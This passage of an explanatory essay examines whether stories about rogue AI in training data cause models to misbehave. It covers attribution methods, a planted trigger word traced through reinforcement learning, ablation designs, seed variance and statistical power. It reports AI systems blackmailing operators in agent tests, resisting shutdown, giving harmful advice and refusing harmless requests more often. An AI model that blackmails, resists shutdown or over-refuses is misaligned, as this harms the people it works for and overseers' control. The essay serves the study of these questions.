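Even without such a choice, the ranking depends on the method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods used gradients (as influence functions do), the model's internal activity, a separate model's measure of similarity, or shared words. Rankings of the training data agreed moderately well between methods of the same kind. Agreement between different kinds was low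 and varied by task, but was similar across models.

This consistency suggests that the methods disagree because they measure different things, not just because of noise. Anyone who reports that "the method ranked science fiction first" therefore needs to name the method and say whether a different kind of method gave the same result. Agreement would still be only mild support for the ranking, because several methods can share a bias towards documents that resemble the output.

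### Behaviour learned by trial and error

An attribution study limited to pretraining text cannot find a cause in post-training. It will always produce a list of top-ranked pretraining documents, even if the behaviour came mainly from rewards in reinforcement learning. Researchers would have to score the data from both stages, which is particularly difficult for reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training data. At each step, the model attempts a task several times, and training makes responses like the highly rewarded ones more likely.

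*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first using a few examples and then strengthening the link with a bonus reward early in reinforcement learning. A good attribution method should pick out the attempts that earned the bonus.

The methods found those attempts at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but mostly because they picked out the period when the model was learning a lot, which happened to be when the bonus was available. Within that period, they did no better than chance. Ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, with no information about the behaviour, also did well, and on two of three seeds it matched or beat the best attribution method.

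Nautiyal then scored individual attempts, but the results changed from seed to seed and when the same saved model produced a fresh set of attempts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one method scored 0.62 on one set and 0.53 on the next. A more promising result held on all three seeds when Nautiyal looked only at the tokens that spelled "QZXBT" instead of the whole response. A blackmail threat has no such unique marker, so tracing it to particular attempts would probably be harder.

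### Predicting misalignment before training

Developers would prefer to find harmful data before they train on it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system could read a fine-tuning dataset and predict which kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery, would increase after training on it. Leading models did poorly when simply asked for a probability. A system that combined an AI auditor's reading of the data with past failure rates did better. Given one case where the misbehaviour increased and one where it did not, the system assigned a higher probability to the case with the increase about 80% of the time.

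The researchers also used the system's signals to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations. Models trained on the remaining data usually gave more aligned answers to multiple-choice questions than models trained on the full collection, but they showed little advantage in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor. OpenAI's synthetic documents likewise changed multiple-choice answers more reliably than other behaviour.

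### Many small causes and interchangeable documents

Even an accurate ranking can miss the main cause when that cause is many documents combined. In Grosse and colleagues' work, a score of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. In the score distributions they examined for eight outputs, no score reached 1 and scores above 0.1 were rare. If a model would give a particular reply once in a million attempts, removing a passage with a score of 0.1 would reduce that to about once in 1.1 million. With a score of that size, the scene with Hal cannot by itself have taught the model to refuse shutdown.

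Many small contributions can add up to a large effect. If ten passages each had a score of 0.05, another 100,000 each had a score of 0.0001, and the scores could be added together, the top ten would contribute 0.5 in total and the others 10. A researcher who read only the top ten would miss the passages responsible for most of the effect. If the ten came from novels and the others from forum posts, the researcher would blame the wrong kind of text.

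Redundant documents cause a different problem. If a hundred documents tell the same story and a model needs only twenty of them to learn its lesson, removing any one changes nothing, so each might get a score near zero even though the lesson came entirely from the group. Influence functions can also underrate such documents because a story produces only a small gradient once the model has learned it well. Plots like Hal's appear in novels, reviews, summaries and jokes, any of which could make up for the loss of another.

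The training examples in the career advice experiment were highly redundant. Training on a random 5% of the 5,900 examples, about 300, made the model as misaligned as training on all of them. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate only from 45% to 40%, perhaps because the remaining examples were more than enough to cause misalignment.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that one can't find the effect of a group of documents by adding up their individual scores, because documents can overlap or depend on each other. It also describes a case in which document rankings failed. Coalson and colleagues had traced toxic language in a small model to its pretraining data. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model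 noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

The document scores had mixed real toxic content with common words and with stray tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues had far more success when they corrected for this and discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens, which cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten. The harmful material was in the corpus, but scoring whole documents was too coarse a way to find it. It could also be too coarse to pick out a long novel with one page on which a computer blackmails its owner.

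### Removing the top-ranked documents and retraining

To find out whether the top-ranked documents cause misbehaviour, researchers have to remove them and retrain the model. They need at least three versions: one trained on all the data, one without the top-ranked documents, and one without a random set of the same size. They train each version with several random seeds and compare how often the models misbehave, preferably when acting as agents and in scenarios that were not used to compute the scores.

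In an earlier version of Nautiyal's experiment with a made-up word, for example, removing the attempts that had earned the bonus reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other attempts changed nothing on any seed. Even without the bonus-earning attempts, the model on the first seed still gave the planted answer about 65% of the time. It had already learned the link before reinforcement learning began, so the check measured only what the bonus added.

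Choosing the random set is harder for stories about AI. If the top-ranked documents are all science fiction and the random ones are mostly recipes and sports reports, a difference in their effects might show only that fiction about AI matters in general. A test of the ranking itself should use a random set of other stories about AI with similar lengths and styles but ordinary scores. A set drawn from the whole corpus is also useful because it shows the effect of removing any text. Researchers can replace the removed documents with neutral text to keep the amount of training equal.

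Suppose models trained on the full dataset blackmail in 60% of runs. The rate falls to 45% when the 10,000 top-ranked stories are left out of training, and to 58% when 10,000 matched stories are left out instead. Leaving out the top-ranked stories therefore reduces blackmail by 13 points more than leaving out similar ones. If the rate were 45% whichever set was left out, stories about AI would seem to contribute, but the ranking would be no better than choosing among them at random.

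If the rate stays at 60% in both cases, the ranking may be wrong, or the remaining documents may be enough to produce the behaviour on their own. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by removing more and more documents, with a matched set for comparison each time. If the remaining documents were sustaining the behaviour, the rate should start to fall once enough of them are gone. *Alignment Pretraining* took this approach to its extreme by removing a whole category, text about AI, without any ranking.

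A similar comparison could test the claim about fiction directly. Researchers could match top-ranked stories with top-ranked non-fiction articles of similar score and length, then remove only the stories from one model's training data and only the articles from another's. If fiction has a special role, removing the stories should reduce blackmail more than removing the articles.

None of these attribution studies ran the retraining check on stories about AI in pretraining data. Grosse and colleagues considered retraining too compute-intensive and instead tested their scores against the nudged version of the finished model. Paulo and colleagues were able to retrain hundreds of models because they fine-tuned on a few thousand examples. Pretraining would require far more compute. Running the check on a small model would require less, but it would leave open whether a larger model had learned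 from the same documents.

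## A study that would give strong support

Strong support for the claim that stories about rogue AI make models misbehave would come from training many models that differ only in whether their data contains such stories, then testing each one as an agent. Published experiments have done parts of this. *Alignment Pretraining* removed real web text, but it trained one model per condition and tested it with two-option questions. OpenAI tested agents, but it also used one model per condition, and it only added text instead of removing any. A better study would mostly need ordinary experimental practice, and the main obstacle is the cost of training enough models.

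### One claim, fixed in advance

The researchers should start from a claim that could turn out to be false. One such claim is that stories in which an AI turns against its operators, in roughly the amount present on the web, raise a finished agent's rate of harmful actions by at least 6 percentage points. If the claim left out the amount of text or the kind of model, its supporters could explain away any disappointing result by saying that the researchers had tested the wrong amount or the wrong kind of model.

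Six points is then the smallest effect of interest, the smallest difference the researchers would consider worth acting on. It happens to equal the rise on the article questions in *Alignment Pretraining* when bad documents were present throughout training. Przybylski and Weinstein used a target in this way to plan their registered report on games. They wanted a 99% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, calculated that this required 443 teenagers, and recruited 1,004.

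The plan should specify one main outcome, such as the average rate of harmful actions across all the test scenarios, and how to score it. It should also set a rule for handling training runs that go wrong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 small models, ten at each of five sizes, with a different seed for each model of the same size. Two of the 50 were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training. A researcher free to discard such runs after seeing their blackmail rates could change the study's result.

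### The texts and the dose

The training texts would be the matched stories about the harbour and similar settings, with the neutral AI story as the main comparison and the human villain story as the second. For each model, the researchers would randomly draw plots from a large pool and randomly assign a condition, which would determine the version of each plot the model was trained on.

The study would train each model on a fresh draw of stories, to reduce the risk that the result depends on one collection. When O'Brien and colleagues repeated their main recipe with a new draw of documents, the model gave harmful advice in 26% of cases instead of 21%.

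Their study also shows why the comparison model needs neutral text. Some of their documents had nothing to do with misconduct, such as a set in which the AI related every question to baking while in the special setting and another in which it talked about the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, these harmless sets still lowered the rate of harmful advice by about 9 points and broader misalignment by about 13, compared with models that had no such documents. Without these controls, a reader would credit the main documents' whole benefit to what they describe about misbehaving AI.

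The researchers should also vary the dose, perhaps with no rogue-AI stories, the natural amount, three times that and ten times that. If the stories cause misbehaviour, larger doses should generally cause more of it, and a steady trend across several doses is unlikely to be luck. But the trend may not be steady. O'Brien and colleagues got the best protection from 300 million tokens of their documents. With 1.8 billion tokens, the rate of harmful advice rose from 26% to 38%. The plan should therefore state which pattern would count as support. The natural dose matters most, because an effect that appears only at ten times that amount would explain little about existing models.

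### Post-training and tests

Every model would then go through the same realistic post-training, including tool use and reinforcement learning. The safety training should be mostly chat, since Anthropic's explanation applies to models trained that way. Each model needs its own post-training run with its own seed, because chance also has a large effect at this stage. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on the same instructions sometimes showed almost no sign of a given cognitive bias with one seed and a strong bias with another.

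O'Brien and colleagues found something similar in reinforcement learning, where the protection failed on at least one seed for all but one of their sets of documents about misconduct. An average misbehaviour rate of 30% could therefore mean that every model misbehaves sometimes, or that most behave well and a few very badly. The researchers should publish the rate for every model they train, including models from studies that find no effect.

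The tests would use agent scenarios that nobody had tried on these models before. To help interpret the results, the researchers would also check whether the models can recall the stories, since a null result means little if they learned nothing from them. They would check whether the models still accept ordinary tasks and do them competently, because an agent that refuses more of everything will also blackmail less. Baines and colleagues found that extra documents left a model's general knowledge almost unchanged but made its preferences less consistent and its refusals of harmless requests somewhat more frequent.

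A second laboratory should then repeat the study, at first with the same documents and plan but its own code and new seeds. OpenAI's follow-up to *Alignment Pretraining* changed too many things at once to count as a repeat of this kind. It would help if the second laboratory doubted the claim, because supporters and sceptics in the dispute over video games have often reached opposite conclusions from the same data.

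### Why the training run is the unit of analysis

Suppose two models, trained on the same text with different random seeds, choose the harmful option in 38% and 42% of 4,000 questions. A researcher who treats each question as a separate observation would calculate that a gap this large arises by chance less than once in a thousand times, and would wrongly attribute it to the training text.

It is a mistake to count questions as the sample when the study compares models, much like questioning one teenager 100 times and counting 100 teenagers. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a practical guide for engineers, calls this mistake pseudoreplication. It advises reducing each independent run to one number and comparing those numbers, with at least ten seeds. In a study of stories, the number would be a model's average rate of harmful actions.

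Some recent papers count training runs rather than test questions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) counts training seeds and notes that 200 test questions do not amount to 200 seeds. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), which reports experiments on removing training data, also counts training runs, with up to three seeds for its 7-billion-parameter models. But some research on misalignment still uses only one seed per configuration. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which presents a detailed new benchmark, acknowledges that its intervals leave out variation between seeds for this reason.

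The usual error bar leaves out variation between training runs, which can be larger than the variation it covers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers retrained a model with only the seed changed, as a control condition, and found that training added roughly twice as much variation as the usual error bar covered. But in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that the scores of ten 7-billion-parameter models varied less between seeds than the usual intervals would suggest. Researchers can only tell which case applies to them by training several models.

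### How many models

The number of runs depends on how much models with different seeds vary and how small a difference the researchers want to detect. A standard approximation for each condition is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

- s is the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.
- d is the difference to detect.
- 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance.
- 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real.

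With a spread of 5 points and a difference of 6, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 25 / 36, or about 11 runs per condition. A pretraining run for *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 H100-hours, where an H100-hour is one hour on one Nvidia H100 chip. Two conditions would need 22 such runs, or 440,000 H100-hours, which is about 18 days on 1,000 chips. The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when samples are small, and an exact calculation gives 12 per condition.

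The 5-point spread is an assumption. Available measurements range from well under 1 point to about 8. For the models that Madaan and colleagues trained, the standard deviation ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 points, depending on the test. But the tests measured knowledge and reasoning, and the researchers kept the order of the training data fixed. Even for ability, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy among eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

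Similar averages can also hide differences in behaviour between training runs. In *PolyPythias*, models that differed only in seed usually had similar accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual questions. *Alignment Pretraining* cites *PolyPythias* as a reason to expect stable training. But *PolyPythias* is weak evidence that blackmail rates would be stable, because it mainly measured accuracy and internal representations, and its largest model had 410 million parameters.

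Measurements of behavior suggest a wider spread. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the harmfulness scores of five similarly fine-tuned models ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. For five models, that range is typical of a standard deviation of about 4 points on a 100-point scale.

The control models that Baines and colleagues trained on unrelated text provide another rough estimate. Models of the same size differed in how much of this text they received, which should have mattered little, and their results showed no steady trend with the amount. Yet the share of decisions that followed the charter ranged from 18% to 29% among four models of 12 billion parameters, and from 26% to 43% among four of 27 billion. The standard deviations were about 5 and 8 points. Each model's share comes from 3,000 decisions, so measurement noise accounts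 for only about 1 point.

The fine-tuning examples in that experiment deliberately fitted two motives, which may have made the models' choices unusually sensitive to chance. But an agent with a gap in its safety training is in much the same position, so this may be the most relevant estimate available.

| Spread between runs | Basis | Runs per condition | H100-hours for two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
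| 2 points | Near the top of the range for ability tests in Madaan and colleagues | 4 | 160,000 |
| 5 points | The assumption above, and the 12-billion-parameter controls in Baines and colleagues | 12 | 480,000 |
| 8 points | The 27-billion-parameter controls in the same study | 29 | 1,160,000 |

A study with three runs per condition and a spread of 5 points across runs could reliably detect only a difference of about 15 points or more. Filtering produced a gap of roughly that size in *Alignment Pretraining*, before post-training reduced it to 4 points.

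Running more tests on each model reduces the number of models a study needs, but only up to a point. Suppose models misbehave in about 30% of runs, and this rate varies by 5 percentage points between seeds. With 100 test runs per model, sampling noise raises the apparent spread to nearly 7 points, and the study needs about 20 models per condition. With 1,000 runs per model, it needs about 12, and further testing hardly lowers that number.

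### A cheaper design

Researchers can save most of the compute by adding the stories in midtraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, this stage used 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, so its share of the compute was about 1,800 H100-hours per run, estimated by token count. Pretraining one checkpoint would take about 18,000 H100-hours, and 24 midtraining runs from it would take about 44,000 more.

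Runs that share a checkpoint also tend to be more alike. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers took a model that was 90% trained and finished its training three times with different data. The average score over ten tests varied by only about 0.1 points across the three runs, although scores on some individual tests varied by more than a point. In the study by Baines and colleagues, control models of the same size also shared a checkpoint, but their choices varied much more, so a shared checkpoint does not guarantee similar conduct.

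It also leaves open whether the effect depends on that particular checkpoint. A better compromise is to pretrain four checkpoints with different seeds, then give each of them three midtraining runs with the villainous AI and three with the neutral text. This gives 12 runs per condition and takes about 116,000 H100-hours before post-training, roughly a quarter of the compute needed to pretrain every model separately. Comparing the conditions within each checkpoint removes the effect of any overall difference between checkpoints. Researchers could save more compute by starting from openly available models.

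Even cheaper methods leave out too much to give strong support. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports experiments on how the mix of pretraining data affects misalignment. The researchers judged that natural-language experiments large enough to give statistically meaningful results would cost too much, so they used small models and an artificial world of simple tasks. These models are cheap enough to train many times, but they cannot learn from a novel.

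A midtraining study could exaggerate the effect of stories scattered through the web, because bad documents in *Alignment Pretraining* had a much larger effect when they came late. It would also test whether extra stories can change a model, while the public claim is about stories already in the data. It would be sensible to run the midtraining study first and pay for a full ablation only if it finds an effect. For the ablation, researchers would pretrain some models without rogue-AI fiction and others without an equal amount of other fiction.

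### When finding no difference is informative

OpenAI reported no significant difference between its three models' average scores on agent tests. With one run per condition, that result is compatible with both no effect and a fairly large one. Researchers need an equivalence test to show that an effect is too small to matter.

The researchers first choose a margin, here 6 points in either direction, and then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the conditions. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, they can conclude that any effect is smaller than 6 points. The interval is 90% because the method checks each end of the margin separately, with a 5% chance of error in each check.

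Suppose models trained on stories about a villainous AI misbehave 1 point more often than those trained on neutral text, with a spread of 5 points between runs. With 11 runs per condition, the interval goes from about −2.7 to 4.7, which is inside the 6-point margin. With three runs per condition, it goes from about −7.7 to 9.7. The difference is not significant in either case, but only the larger study is evidence against an effect as large as 6 points. If the true effect is zero, researchers need about 13 runs per condition for an 80% chance that the interval will fall inside the margin.

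Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues (2022) reasoned this way about games in *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect*. They considered a margin of half a point on a 7-point anger scale for each extra hour of daily play, and the intervals for both games fell inside it. By their best estimate, an *Apex Legends* player would need to play 50 more hours a day for anger to fall by half a point, but near the edge of the interval, 1.6 extra hours would be enough for a half-point change. They offered the margin as an illustration, but a study meant to settle an argument should fix its margin beforehand.

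Positive results need the same care. If 12 runs per condition yield a difference of exactly 6 points, the 95% interval goes from about 2 to 10. The stories would then have some effect, but it might be much smaller than the 6 points the researchers had decided was worth acting on.

### The share of misbehaviour due to the text

Once researchers have rates with and without the material, they can calculate an attributable share, which is the fraction of the misbehaviour that disappears when the material is removed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, filtering out text about AI cut misaligned choices on the article questions from 45% to 31%, so the attributable share in that comparison is 14/45, or 31%. On the same questions after post-training, the share was 4/35, or 11%.

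Neither figure measures the share due to fiction alone, because the filter removed nearly all text about AI. Both are also very uncertain. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, the 95% interval for a difference of 14 points between two single runs goes from almost zero to 28, and the share could be from almost zero to 62%. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the share would be between about 19% and 43%.

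The choice of denominator matters too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* divides a rise in misbehaviour by the largest rise possible. If the rate goes from 31% to 45%, it has risen 14 points out of a possible 69, or 20%. Dividing the same 14 points by the final rate of 45% gives 31%, which makes the effect sound larger. Researchers should therefore always publish the misbehaviour rates before and after.

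The shares of different causes add up to 100% only if the causes act separately. If blackmail needs both rogue-AI stories and a gap in safety training, removing either one eliminates most of it, so the two shares add up to far more than 100%.

The shares can also add up to far less than 100%. Suppose the model could learn blackmail equally well from stories about fictional AIs or about human criminals. Removing either kind of story might lower the blackmail rate only from 40% to 36%, a share of 10% each, while removing both might lower it to 4%. Each kind would look unimportant, although together they account for 90%. A headline such as "fiction causes a third of AI misconduct" would be misleading even if the calculation were correct, because the share depends on what else is in the training data and on how the developer post-trains the model.

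### Grades of evidence

The evidence for a causal claim about stories can be of very different strength.

| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestive | The misbehaviour resembles the stories, or an attribution method ranks them highly | The passage about Hal and the reply about shutdown |
| Weak | Adding good stories reduces the misbehaviour | Anthropic's remedies for blackmail |
| Moderate | Adding or removing text changes a small model's answers, with one run per condition | *Alignment Pretraining* |
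| Strong | Matched fiction changes how agents act after realistic post-training, with many runs and a registered plan | None known |
| Very strong | A second laboratory confirms the result, and an ablation in a frontier-scale agent agrees | None known |

The evidence is moderate for text about AI in general, but still suggestive or weak for fiction on its own. A poorly executed study can also provide weaker evidence than its grade implies. A careful experiment on small models would be stronger evidence than a comparison of one pair of frontier models, each trained with a different seed.

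Several results would count against the claim. The most direct would be an equivalence test in which agents trained on stories about a villainous AI behaved almost the same as agents trained on neutral text at every dose, even though they remembered the stories. If stories about human villains raised the rate of misbehavior as much as stories about AI villains, the effect would not depend on the villain being an AI. And if removing all rogue-AI fiction changed nothing while removing news and safety research lowered the rate, that would point to the news and research as the cause rather than the fiction.

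Supporters should say beforehand which of these results they would accept. In OpenAI's experiment, bad documents made blackmail less common, which the salience hypothesis could explain. But if self-fulfilling misalignment explains increases and salience explains decreases, together they can fit any result. Lacko and colleagues made the same complaint about theories of violent games.

### Whether precaution needs this much evidence

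A developer might object that none of this is necessary, because adding documents about well-behaved AI takes little effort and seems to help, whatever caused the misbehaviour. Waiting for a study with dozens of models would delay that improvement. Early official guidance on video games rested on a similar argument. According to Przybylski and Weinstein, most organisations began from the precautionary principle, which favours protective measures when a risk is plausible, even if the science is incomplete.

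The objection is largely right about good documents. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding them late in training lowered the average score on seven ability tests by only about 2 points. But adding them throughout training lowered the average by about 4 points, and scores on two of the tests fell by 11 points.

Filtering is harder to defend as a precaution because it could make a finished model slightly worse. Models trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI have sometimes turned out better after post-training. Asking people to stop writing stories about dangerous AI would mean giving up far more for an uncertain benefit. The US Supreme Court decided in 2011 that the evidence of harm from violent video games was too weak to justify laws against selling them to minors.

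The stronger reply is that a wrong diagnosis draws effort away from fixing other causes. If blackmail comes mainly from rewards for finishing tasks, a team that spends months curating fiction leaves those rewards in place. The team may also believe it has solved the problem, because a model can endorse the rules in its documents and still break them, as the model trained on the charter did.

How much evidence a developer needs depends on what it plans to do. Moderate evidence is enough to justify adding a few hundred million tokens of good documents, provided that work on post-training continues, but not to justify announcing that science fiction caused a particular model's behaviour or to stop investigating other causes. A developer who adds good documents can also learn about their effect by training several small copies of the model with neutral text of the same length and publishing how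 all of them behave.
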